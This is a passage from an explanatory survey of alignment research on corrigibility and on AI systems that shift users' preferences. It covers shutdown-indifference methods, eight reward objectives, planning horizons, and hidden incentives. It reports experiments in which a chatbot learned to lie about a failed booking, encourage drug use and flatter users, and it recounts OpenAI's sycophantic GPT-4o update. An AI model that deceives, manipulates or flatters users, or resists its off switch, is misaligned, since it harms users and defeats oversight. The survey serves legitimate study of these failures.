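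Indifference is fragile, however. If the trip to the father costs the child one point, asking him is worth 19 and asking the mother is worth 20, so the child asks her and is never corrected. Similarly, an agent that is indifferent to its off switch has no reason to repair it. Arbital's *Utility indifference* therefore separately requires that the system wants to preserve the switch.

The agent also doesn't prepare for the change. A child who will become a doctor next year might sell their medical textbooks today for a small profit, because they plan as if they would stay in banking.

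Armstrong and O'Rourke admit that the compensation is unstable, since an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting it from its program. They suggest subtracting slightly less than V(R′, h). If the child's compensation subtracted only 99% of V(R′, h), asking the father would be worth 20.01, which would give the child a small reason to seek the correction. The compensation must also be based on the agent's own estimates of its future reward, because the incentive would return if the agent estimated the compensation to be too large or too small.

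Designers can also make an agent indifferent to chosen parts of the world by editing the model it plans with. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) shows that this is always possible. In the extreme case, deleting every reward from the model makes the agent indifferent to everything, but also useless. The difficulty is removing the unwanted incentive while keeping the agent useful.

More recent proposals aim for more than indifference. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks several utility functions in strict order and puts the ordinary task last, so that no gain on the task, such as saving a bus fare, could outweigh a higher-ranked safety goal. The paper proves that its form of corrigibility holds exactly for a single step, and that a corrigible agent need not benefit people overall.

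*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to convert any goal into one under which the agent accepts shutdown and neither prevents nor causes a press of the shutdown button. An extension covers new agents that the agent creates. Unlike the off-switch game, the method doesn't require an agent that already tries to maximise a human's utility. But the original goal must still lead the agent to keep people informed enough to know when to shut it down, and to make sure that shutdown does no harm.

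*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that an agent be indifferent to causing shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to shut it down. It also allows the right response to a shutdown request to depend on the circumstances.

### Leaving a protected variable out of the objective

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls parts of the world "delicate" if designers don't want the agent to use them as a means to an end. A person's political beliefs are an example, because it is hard to say what they should be and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating them.

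The agent maximises only the effects of its actions that don't run through the delicate variable Z. To evaluate an action a, the designers choose a default action ā and calculate

E[U with action a and Z set to Z_ā]

where U is the total reward and Z_ā is the course that Z would have taken after ā. This course doesn't depend on a, so the agent can't raise its score by changing Z.

Designers can estimate Z_ā in three ways: by simulating a trusted default policy, by applying a rule for how Z normally develops, or by holding Z fixed at its current value. Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier methods are special cases. For example, counterfactual reward learning treats the reward function as delicate and simulates a default policy, while current-RF optimisation holds the function fixed.

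In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and a standard agent pushes the person into a river to get past. If the person's position is treated as delicate and fixed at its current value, the agent plans as if the short way would stay blocked, so it goes the long way.

With these payoffs, pushing the person and then going the long way would also score 1, so the agent needs at least a small penalty for delay to rule this out. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. It has no reason to help them out of the river, because its reward doesn't include their welfare.

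Removing the incentive therefore makes the agent safe only if the agent's side effects on the delicate variable are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability, and it did not hold in their second test. They simulated a system that recommended articles to ten types of user and earned a point for each click. Users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty to the service.

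All three ways of estimating Z_ā reduced the change in preferences compared with ordinary training, without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. But preferences still changed. Even completely random recommendations changed them somewhat, and accurate ones changed them more because users kept seeing the same topics.

The method takes little computation only if designers have a simulator. Without one, experiments can't identify these path-specific effects over more than one time step unless designers make further assumptions. Designers also have to measure the delicate variable, which is difficult for beliefs. They must also decide which variables deserve protection, which is an ethical question.

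### One complaint under four methods

Suppose the dinner service orders a curry that makes Alice ill. She complains, and the company replaces the service's reward function R with R′. The default policy of ordering pasta every night would never have led to this complaint.

A counterfactual agent keeps R, unless the complaint reveals something that would also have changed its reward function under the default. The algebraic method combines R and R′. If the service expected a 10% chance that a curry would change its reward function from R to R′, the correction is 0.1R − 0.1R′, and the function after the complaint is 0.9R′ + 0.1R. R′ gets most of the weight because the service thought a complaint was unlikely. But if Alice enjoys the curry and says nothing, the function becomes 1.1R − 0.1R′, which gives the service a small incentive to do badly by R′, the standard that her complaint would have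 set.

A compensated agent adopts R′ in full, but has no reason to make complaining easy. A path-specific agent that treats its reward function as delicate can also adopt R′ if it uses its current reward function as the baseline for each new decision. If the baseline were fixed at the start of the service, the agent would ignore her.

| Method | What designers must choose | Response to the complaint | Effects on people that can go unscored | Main computing cost |
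|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual reward | A default policy | Usually ignores it | Anything the counterfactual function omits, including harm from gathering information | Simulating a second course of events for each plan |
| Algebraic correction | A default policy | Accepts it to the extent that it was unexpected | Anything the corrected function omits; negative weights can also reward harm | Expected reward functions for every history and action considered |
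| Compensation | Which changes to compensate | Accepts it in full | Anything the current function omits, including harm from failing to prepare for a change | Estimating future reward under both functions |
| Path-specific objective | The delicate variables and their baseline | Accepts it if the baseline starts from the current function | Side effects on the delicate variables | Predicting the delicate variables under the baseline |

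## Which preferences should an agent serve when its actions change them?

Compensation and path-specific objectives can remove an agent's reason to change a reward function, but designers still have to decide which function the agent should serve. The decision is hardest when the function represents a person's preferences. If an assistant changes what someone wants, that person's earlier and later selves may disagree about whether it helped.

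### Bob before and after the conspiracy theories

If one policy is best under every reward function a person could come to have, the agent can follow it without choosing between them. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous when no such policy exists. To check for this, the modeller takes each reward function, uses it to score every step from first to last, and lists the policies with the highest expected total. The problem is ambiguous if no policy is on every list.

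In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, an AI system chooses at each step whether to influence him or do nothing. Influencing him makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, while doing nothing lets him return to his natural state. The paper's appendix lists the rewards for its AI personal trainer example, which it describes as mathematically identical. The corresponding rewards for Bob are as follows.

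| Bob's state | Reward if the system does nothing | Reward if the system influences him |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

No policy is best under both of Bob's reward functions. In his natural state, he wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. As a conspiracy theorist, he wants it to keep showing them, even if he loses interest. Over ten steps, constant influence is worth −1,000 under his natural reward function and 1,000 under his conspiracy-theorist one, while inaction is worth 100 under the first and −1,000 under the second.

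One possible answer is an objective called real-time reward, which scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. The totals below assume that Bob starts in his natural state.

| Number of steps | Influence throughout | Inaction throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

The first step of influence earns 110 less than inaction, and each later step earns 90 more. Over three steps or more, a system that maximises real-time reward therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. (One appendix table lists this as optimal at every horizon, which doesn't fit these rewards.)

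A defender of real-time reward might reply that if Bob really objects to spending years as a conspiracy theorist, his initial score should be much lower than −100, and lower still the longer it would last. Carroll and colleagues answer that natural Bob would then be choosing his score to outweigh his later self's. The later self could raise his own score in response, and the two would keep adjusting their scores indefinitely.

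They also point out that real-time reward assumes we can compare scores a person gives at different times. Suppose Alice gives pasta 2 points and curry 1 when she is glum, and 12 and 11 when she is cheerful. Pasta is better under both reward functions, so the problem isn't ambiguous. But if one curry would make her cheerful permanently, a dinner service maximising real-time reward orders the curry first. That is sensible if Alice enjoys dinner more when she is cheerful, but a mistake if she only scores everything higher.

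### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward with seven other objectives. In the table below, R(t; θ) is the reward the person would give step t if their reward parameter were θ. Their parameter is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θ_H at the end. The verdicts apply when Bob starts in his natural state and the system plans at least three steps ahead (except under the myopic objective).

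| Objective | What the agent maximises | Reason for it | What happens to Bob | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σₜ R(t; θₜ) | Only the present self experiences each moment | Becomes a conspiracy theorist | The agent gains by making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Σₜ R(t; θ_H) | People often judge better in hindsight | Becomes a conspiracy theorist | The agent can choose who will judge it |
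| Initial reward | Σₜ R(t; θ₀) | The agent gets no credit for changing the standard | Is left alone | It can entrench initial preferences, or push people away from them |
| Natural-shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ Pₜ(θ) · R(t; θ), where Pₜ(θ) is the probability of θ at step t under inaction | People should be free to develop as they would have without the agent | Is left alone | It gives no credit for improving on that development, and can still cause harmful influence |
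| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ R(t; θₜ), using only policies under which the reward function evolves as it would under inaction | It rules out influence | Is left alone | It also rules out good influence, and may leave little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | R(t; θₜ) for the current step only | An agent that ignores the future has no reason to shape it | Is left alone | Some influence pays off at once, and the agent is less capable |
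| Privileged reward | Σₜ R(t; θ*), for a chosen θ* | One reward function may be the right one | Depends on the choice of θ* | Somebody has to choose θ* |
| ParetoUD | No single sum; every θ must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | No possible self should be worse off because the system exists | Is left alone | Often only inaction qualifies |

Final reward favours influence even more than real-time reward does, because natural Bob's objection doesn't count at all. With only one step, the final Bob gives that step 100 points if he was influenced and 10 if he was left alone.

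Privileged reward works well if the designers pick the right self. One candidate is the person as they would be if they knew more and thought more clearly. Philosophers have proposed a similar standard, the ideal observer, which Roderick Firth said must know everything. Nobody can put a real person in that state and ask them, so Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could learn such a reward function. If designers instead choose among the selves Bob could actually become, they have to settle the question those selves disagree about.

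### Serving people as they were at the start

An agent that maximises initial reward gains nothing from changing the preferences it is judged by. It leaves Bob alone if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the agent learns his preferences, it keeps him one, and would draw him back in if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences every few months might not help, because Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories each time.

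The same objective can push people away from their initial preferences. Derek's assistant, for example, fulfills his original wish to be a poet, but in doing so changes him so that he no longer wants to be one. It keeps encouraging him to be a poet even once he dislikes the life.

Natural-shifts reward has the same flaw. Without the assistant, Derek would have kept his ambition and done nothing about it, so the assistant scores his life as a poet by that ambition. An assistant that maximises final reward encourages him at every step except the last. This is probably because Derek regains his old ambition when the encouragement stops, and then looks back with approval on years of poetry that he disliked at the time.

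An agent that maximises real-time reward leaves Derek alone, which Carroll and colleagues consider the better result, although they allow that readers may disagree. They judge that real-time reward works well for Derek and badly for natural Bob, and that initial reward does the opposite. The two bad outcomes differ because Derek's later self suffers for his earlier self's ambition, while Bob's later self is content with a life that his earlier self would have hated.

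### A policy that every possible self accepts

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to avoid choosing between selves. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy π has this property if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward when θ scores every step. A second condition, Pareto efficiency, selects among the policies that pass. It rejects a policy if another one that passes is better under at least one reward function and worse under none.

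This allows some influence. For example, a language tutor may change what a student cares about, as long as every self the student could become prefers having the tutor to not having one.

This freedom quickly disappears when the reachable selves disagree. Natural Bob loses 110 points whenever the system influences him instead of doing nothing, so any policy that might influence him fails the test. The same happens whenever one reachable self thinks inaction is strictly better than everything else, however unlikely that self is and however much the others would gain. For example, tired Diana's preferences rule out the trainer's nudges, and the unhappy poet's preferences rule out Derek's career.

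Inaction always passes ParetoUD's comparison with inaction, but it fails the efficiency condition if some policy is better for one self and worse for none. *Constructive Alignment* therefore overstates a fair point when it objects that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, which would make the criterion nearly useless in practice. It is unclear how often real systems have a policy that improves on inaction in this way. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system has none, its designers might ask whether to build it.

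ParetoUD can also allow influence that looks harmful. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. His score then rises from −1 to 0 by his original standard, but it is −5 by his new one, mostly because he worries so much.

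Carroll and colleagues list making Charlie anxious as optimal under ParetoUD, and mark the result as hard to assess. The policy passes because each version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one. The anxious Charlie worries however much he drinks, so the worry makes no difference when he compares the two policies. A reward function in a DR-MDP scores actions and their results in the world, but cannot directly score the change from one reward function to another, so Charlie has no way to object to becoming anxious. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their model and suggest letting reward functions evaluate such changes.

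### How far ahead the agent should plan

The planning horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards an agent takes into account. Some researchers have argued for short horizons, so that agents have no reason to work on people over time. Others have found influence that pays off within a single step, or that disappears when the horizon gets longer. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these findings by separating three effects of a longer horizon:

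- more kinds of influence become possible, because some take many steps to carry out
- influence has more time to repay what it costs at the start
- the agent can see long-term costs that a shorter horizon would hide.

The system can change Bob's preferences in one step. Doing so is a loss at first, and later gains make it worthwhile only if the system plans at least three steps ahead.

A theorem generalises this result for real-time reward. It covers problems with a finite number of states, no randomness and exactly two reward functions for the person, who starts with one and switches permanently to the other only if the agent takes a particular action. If some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step after causing the switch than any policy can earn without ever causing it, every optimal policy causes the switch once the horizon is long enough.

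The reason is that the system loses a limited amount of reward in reaching the point of influence, while the advantage afterwards grows with every step. If Bob's conversion were permanent, the averages would be 100 with influence and 10 without. In the example he reverts when the system does nothing, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, although the arithmetic is the same.

The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon has to be, and it doesn't cover influence whose benefits fade. It also doesn't determine whether the influence is bad for the person. For example, a tutor who makes a student love mathematics could satisfy the same conditions.

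A short horizon is worse in the case of clickbait. A misleading headline gets an immediate click, but the user becomes disillusioned and gets less from later recommendations. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest news story earns 3 points, clickbait earns 5 from a user who still trusts the service, and either earns 1 from a disillusioned user. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait. Over ten steps, clickbait at the start would earn 5 + 9 × 1 = 14, while honest news throughout would earn 30. The best plan, nine steps of honest news followed by clickbait, earns 32.

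With a long horizon, the agent therefore postpones clickbait until the last step, when it has no later reward to lose. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. In their version of the example, initial reward and natural-shifts reward both lead to clickbait at every step, probably because both score each headline as a user who still trusted the service would.

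The effects can also follow one another. In a constructed example from the appendix, an agent that leaves the person alone earns 1 point per step. An agent that influences them loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, until the rewards become negative.

| Planning horizon | Is influence possible? | Which earns more? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | No | No choice to make |
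| 2 to 5 steps | Yes | Leaving the person alone |
| 6 to 15 steps | Yes | Influence |
| 16 steps or more | Yes | Leaving the person alone |

A designer who tested this agent with horizons of three and five steps could easily conclude that planning further ahead was safe. When several kinds of influence are possible, each can have its own thresholds. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that can use clickbait or encourage addiction. A horizon long enough to remove the incentive to use clickbait may also be long enough to create an incentive to encourage addiction.

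### Past ambitions and future selves

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the source of Derek's case, Parfit asks whether past desires still count. He distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence from those that aren't. If Alice wants curry tomorrow, she probably wants it only if she still feels like it then. Derek's ambition has no such condition, because he wants to be a poet whether or not he will enjoy it.

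This distinction explains why an agent shouldn't always follow the latest preference or always follow the earliest. An agent that always follows the latest treats Derek's ambition like a craving for curry, while one that always follows the earliest treats a craving as a lifelong commitment. But the distinction doesn't settle Bob's case, because both of his reward functions are unconditional, so each covers what should happen even while he has the other.

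Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) offers a way to combine them. As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* summarises his view, rational choice should be guided by a weighted combination of the values of a person's past, present and anticipated future selves. In Bob's case, let w be the weight of his natural self and 1 − w that of the conspiracy theorist. Each step is then worth

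influence: −100w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 200w
inaction: 10w − 100(1 − w) = 110w − 100

Under the formula, inaction is better if w is more than 20/31, or about 65%. With equal weights, the system should turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

It also matters whether the agent can change the weights. If they are fixed in advance, the weighted sum is a single fixed reward function, and the objective becomes a form of privileged reward. The agent can't gain by creating a self with more weight, although it may still influence people as a side effect, as Derek's assistant does. If a self gets more weight the longer it lasts, the agent can gain by creating one that is easily satisfied and preserving it. Anticipated future selves pose a similar problem because the agent's actions partly determine which selves to anticipate.

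Giving future selves no weight also has drawbacks. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argued in 2014 that some experiences change a person's values substantially. An assistant that holds people to their present values may keep them from such experiences. In the paper's model, stronger anchoring to past preferences lowered the population's utility across a range of conditions. The paper suggests that frequently updating the assistant's picture of its users could offset some of this loss. That may work for ordinary growth, but in Bob's case a system that updated quickly would adopt the conspiracy theorist's reward function sooner.

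Many people would say that Bob's later preferences should count for less because of how he came by them. Nora Ammann calls this the problem of legitimate value change. Some changes in what people value deserve respect and others don't, so an AI system that can cause both kinds has to tell them apart. To do that, it needs information about why a person's preferences changed, as well as what they were before and after.

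### Changing answers about who gets a kidney

It is hard to tell from people's choices alone why their preferences changed, even when no AI system is involved. Keswani and colleagues studied kidney allocation and tried to find out why participants changed their answers when the same comparison was repeated.

The study had five sessions, with up to three days between them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks. Only 132 of these completed all five sessions, so the analysis also includes people who completed three or four.

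Each comparison described two patients by eight features, including their number of dependent children, their years on the waiting list and any violent crimes. The six repeated comparisons appeared twice in each session. In the easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the hardest, four features favoured each patient.

The researchers then fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's choices in each session. A participant's models tended to agree less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). To look for different patterns of change, the researchers split participants at the median, once by how consistently they answered the repeated comparisons and once by how well their models agreed from one session to the next.

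| Answers | Models | Participants | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More consistent | More consistent | 147 | Started with relatively few features and came to rely more on the most important ones |
| More consistent | Less consistent | 49 | Simplified in a similar way, but started with more features |
| Less consistent | More consistent | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
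| Less consistent | Less consistent | 153 | Kept using many features, but changed how much each one mattered |

The researchers split the sample at the median, so about half the participants count as less consistent by definition. The table describes differences within the sample, not how many people have unstable morals.

The participants who simplified their decisions show how hard it is to judge whether a change in preferences is legitimate, because two explanations predict the same pattern of choices. The participants may have got tired and no longer read everything, in which case an AI system should probably follow their earlier, more careful answers. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them by making the choices, and then the later answers are the better guide.

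The members of the least consistent group may not have formed settled preferences yet, in which case a system should wait and ask again. Or they may have thought about each case separately because so much was at stake. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a system would need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

Inconsistent participants were also harder to predict. A neural network trained on each participant's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for those who were less consistent on both measures than for those who were more consistent on both. For a language model trained on all participants' choices, the gap was 5 points. The network's predictions for the least consistent group also got worse with time since training, clearly so in three of four tests.

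In the study, laypeople answered questions about imaginary patients over about two weeks, so the results can't show how moral views change over years or how doctors would answer. They do give some idea of how noisy the evidence is before an agent tries to influence anyone. A system that observes only choices could easily attribute the effects of its own influence to fatigue or reflection.

### Limiting influence instead of choosing a self

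*Constructive Alignment* argues that AI systems unavoidably affect how people form preferences, so designers should govern that influence. The paper bases this on three claims. People have several layers of preferences, from momentary wants through practical goals and identities to abstract values. These layers change over time. And people form preferences partly by interacting with others, with tools and with whoever asks them what they want.

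The paper also argues that influencing preferences is not wrong in itself. An agent that never influenced anyone's preferences could not teach fairness and self-control, as schools try to do, or make people want to stop smoking, as public health campaigns try to do.

Its model adds two things to a DR-MDP. The person's beliefs about the world are separate from their preferences, and the design of the interaction, such as how the system frames a question, is separate from the AI system's own actions. The system tries to increase an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

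- **Inner coherence:** it may not cause more than a set amount of conflict between layers of preference.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person must not be too dissatisfied when they look back at the end.
- **Bounded influence:** their preferences may not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it may not be expected to increase factual error in the beliefs that shape their preferences.
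- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure it is of what they want, the more it should keep their options open.

Separating beliefs from preferences lets us treat Bob and Diana differently, which their identical DR-MDPs did not allow. If the conspiracy theories are false, showing them to Bob makes his beliefs less accurate and violates epistemic integrity, whereas nudging Diana to exercise need not mislead her.

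The other constraints distinguish the two cases less well. Reflective endorsement doesn't protect Bob, because once he is a conspiracy theorist, he approves of the change. Bounded influence could protect him, but if it measures both changes on the same scale, a limit strict enough to protect Bob would also stop the trainer from nudging Diana.

Bounded influence has another weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. It compares only a person's expected preferences under the system's policy and under the baseline. Suppose a news service is equally likely to push a reader far to the left or equally far to the right. These effects average out, so the measured influence is zero, although the reader is certain to end up with more extreme views. An unriggable learning process has the same weakness. Comparing the full probability distributions, as Carroll and colleagues do in their definition of influence,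 would fix it.

The paper raises several objections to its own proposal. Its constraints are only one possible set, and it doesn't specify how to measure conflict between layers, how much influence to allow or which baseline to use. The system also can't observe preferences or beliefs directly, so it has to infer them from the same kind of evidence that was hard to interpret in the kidney study. And a baseline of no intervention is a poor standard for someone already heading towards addiction or violence, since protecting that person's ability to choose may require intervention.

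Someone therefore has to decide what counts as a factual error and how much influence is too much, and the people affected may disagree. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that, in a democracy, people must be able to challenge consequential decisions through procedures they recognise as legitimate. Such procedures would let natural Bob object before the system influences him, but they would be less useful to him afterwards because he would no longer have a complaint.

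## What do these models say about the alignment of AI systems in use?

Developers decide how to collect feedback and how to train on it, and these decisions determine whose evaluations count and whether the system can influence those evaluations. Developers usually make these decisions without explicitly choosing one of the eight objectives.

### How the loop closes

In a single round of RLHF, developers train the chatbot against a fixed reward model. The chatbot may discover answers that the reward model overrates, but it cannot rig the process of learning the reward, because its answers do not change the reward model. However, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* points out that this optimises the chatbot for a snapshot of people's preferences, while the people and the world keep changing.

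When a chatbot is retrained repeatedly, its behaviour can affect its later reward, because the people who rate its answers in one round may have spent months using the previous version. OpenAI wrote in its May 2025 post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each with new training.

Live feedback makes the connection more direct, because the person in the conversation also rates it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists reasons why developers find this attractive: users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are free, they track the satisfaction companies want to increase, and they allow a model to adapt to each user.

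Personalisation can create a feedback loop without any retraining. If an assistant keeps notes on Alice, what it tells her today affects what she says tomorrow. The assistant then adds what she says to its notes, which shape its next answers.

A closed loop makes influence possible, but training encourages it only if an answer gets credit for what happens afterwards. Suppose an assistant's flattery in June makes Alice rate it more generously in July. If training uses her July ratings to score only the July answers, the June flattery gets no extra reward from them.

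Credit can still pass from one round to the next in less obvious ways. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender system that always shows whatever has the highest predicted effect on a long-term measure, such as whether users stay with the service. Each choice looks short-sighted, but the company regularly retrains the predictor on data gathered under the latest version, and alternating between retraining and choosing the highest-scoring option is a known way to find the best long-term policy. The system's planning horizon is then roughly as long as that of the longest-term measure it uses. Imperfect predictions, changes in users that have other causes, and platforms' filtering and reordering of results may weaken this effect.

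Developers have also begun to specify part of the target in written documents. In constitutional training, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* discusses OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, which contrasts predictable rules with judgement that can adapt to new situations. Such documents make the intended reward function easier to inspect and revise, but the implemented reward function is still the score that the training system computes after applying the text.

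### Whose evaluations each method uses

Carroll and colleagues matched common training methods to the objectives they most resemble.

| Method | What counts as one step | Closest objective |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for recommender systems, with clicks as reward | One recommendation | Real-time reward |
| Recommender system that maximises immediate engagement | One recommendation | Myopic reward |
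| Standard RLHF for chatbots | One token (a word or part of a word) | Final reward |
| Standard RLHF for chatbots | One whole answer | Myopic reward |
| Training on whole conversations, with a rating after every answer | One answer | Real-time reward |
| Training on whole conversations, with one rating at the end | One answer | Final reward |
| Reward model learned in advance, then optimised over long simulated conversations | One answer | Initial reward |

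Standard RLHF appears twice because the match depends on how the modeller divides up time, and the two interpretations can give opposite predictions. Suppose a single answer could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The answer earns 100 points if he judges it by the standards he has after reading it, but −100 if he uses the standards he had before. The training code is the same in both cases, so which interpretation applies depends on whether reading an answer changes how raters judge it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that flattery, an authoritative tone and hidden information could all have this effect.

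The match also relies on three assumptions: the information available to the system reveals the rater's cognitive state, people in the same state change in the same way, and training covers the states the system will meet later. If these fail, the reward model blends the judgements of many people at many moments. Carroll and colleagues liken this to a privileged reward objective, except that the privileged reward function may not belong to any person. They see no reason to expect the blend to balance people's conflicting preferences well.

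Annotators also often judge conversations they took no part in. A chatbot trained on their ratings has an incentive to influence the annotator, and Alice's preferences matter only as far as the annotator considers them. Carroll and colleagues offer their mapping as an informal starting point. It is best used to ask whose judgement a particular system is trained on and when that person gives it.

### Early experiments on hidden incentives

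Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, investigated whether changing the training method could make a system exploit its influence even if its reward stayed the same. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance. A present incentive is revealed if the learning algorithm would find that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it would not. A system may behave well only because an incentive that its designers never noticed is hidden under its current learning algorithm.

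In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its reward at the next step by one point. The agent was supposed to consider only its current reward, so it should always defect. Agents trained with a simple algorithm almost always did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate. A learner that had been cooperating was still collecting the benefits when the algorithm compared scores, so it was more likely to be copied.

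Q-learning could fail the test even without a population. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It tended to repeat its last action, so cooperation usually followed cooperation, and the algorithm credited the current action with a reward that the previous one had earned.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing a user an article increased their interest in its topic, and how often users came back depended on how much the top article interested them. Population-based training made the system's predictions more accurate, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, it caused more change when accuracy was above 60% and less when accuracy was low.

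To hide the incentive again, the researchers moved learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another. This worked well in the small tests but not in the recommender. They had programmed the simulated users to be changeable, so the experiment can't show how much real users change. But it shows that designers can't infer a system's incentives from its reward function alone.

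### Predicting how a recommender will change its users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to measure how a recommender would change users' preferences before it is released. They trained a model on records of what users had been shown and what they had chosen. The model estimates a user's current preferences and predicts the next choice. They then fed its predictions back in as if they were real choices, to simulate how the user's preferences would change under the new recommender.

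To judge the change, they compared it with "natural" preference shifts, which they approximated by showing users random items. To measure the distance between the two, they scored the items a user chose under the new recommender twice, once by the preferences the recommender had produced and once by those the user would have developed naturally. An article worth 8 by the first standard and 3 by the second adds 5 to the distance.

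In the simulation, reinforcement learning drove users' preferences towards a single point, although they naturally drifted in the opposite direction. A recommender that looked only one step ahead had the same effect, but a weaker one. On the researchers' measure, the reinforcement learning system did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than a system penalised for unnatural shifts. The learned model predicted how users' preferences would change almost as well as a method given the true rules.

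The users were simulated, and the method assumes a known link between people's preferences and their choices. The penalty also discourages good changes that random recommendations would not have caused. Despite these limits, the short-sighted recommender's influence on users is a useful warning, because keeping a system short-sighted is one of the simplest proposed remedies.

### Chatbots trained to please simulated users

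Williams and colleagues studied a language model rather than a toy learner. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the highly rated and poorly rated conversations, then repeated the process with the new version.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
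|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a broken booking tool | A booking that seemed to succeed | To lie that it had succeeded, or talk the user out of travelling |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | The user took the step and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

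The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Few real users would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers reduced the share of simulated users who did. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their drug use, while treating the others properly. A small minority is enough because the model can earn good ratings from both groups by answering them differently. Paid annotators are harder to exploit because the model usually knows nothing about the individual who will rate it.

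The attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding safety data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another language model judged harmful often helped, but in the booking task it replaced lies with subtler attempts to discourage users from travelling. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no deterioration, and when 2% of users were exploitable, they showed no difference from the original model. A test that averages over ordinary conversations is unlikely to detect behaviour that appears with only a few users.

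These results involve several of the failures that the formal models distinguish. The therapy model mostly satisfies a wish the user already has. The booking model falsifies the information the rating depends on, much like holding a photograph in front of the smile detector. The advice task comes closest to steering, because the model improves its later ratings by changing what the user does. So only part of the evidence is about changing people's preferences.

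No real person took part, and the researchers' prompts determined what the simulated users would reward. The researchers argue that the 2% result makes this less important, because some real users probably do give such ratings. They also cite a user study by Wen and others from the same year, which found that RLHF could teach models to convince human evaluators that wrong answers were right. That study is evidence for the general concern in lower-stakes tasks, but not for the more extreme behaviour in the therapy setting.

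### The GPT-4o update

Less than six months after Williams and colleagues published their results, a similar problem occurred in a product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then began withdrawing it three days later. In its May post, the company wrote that the new version had tried to please users by flattering them, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

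The update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. Offline tests looked good, and people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy.

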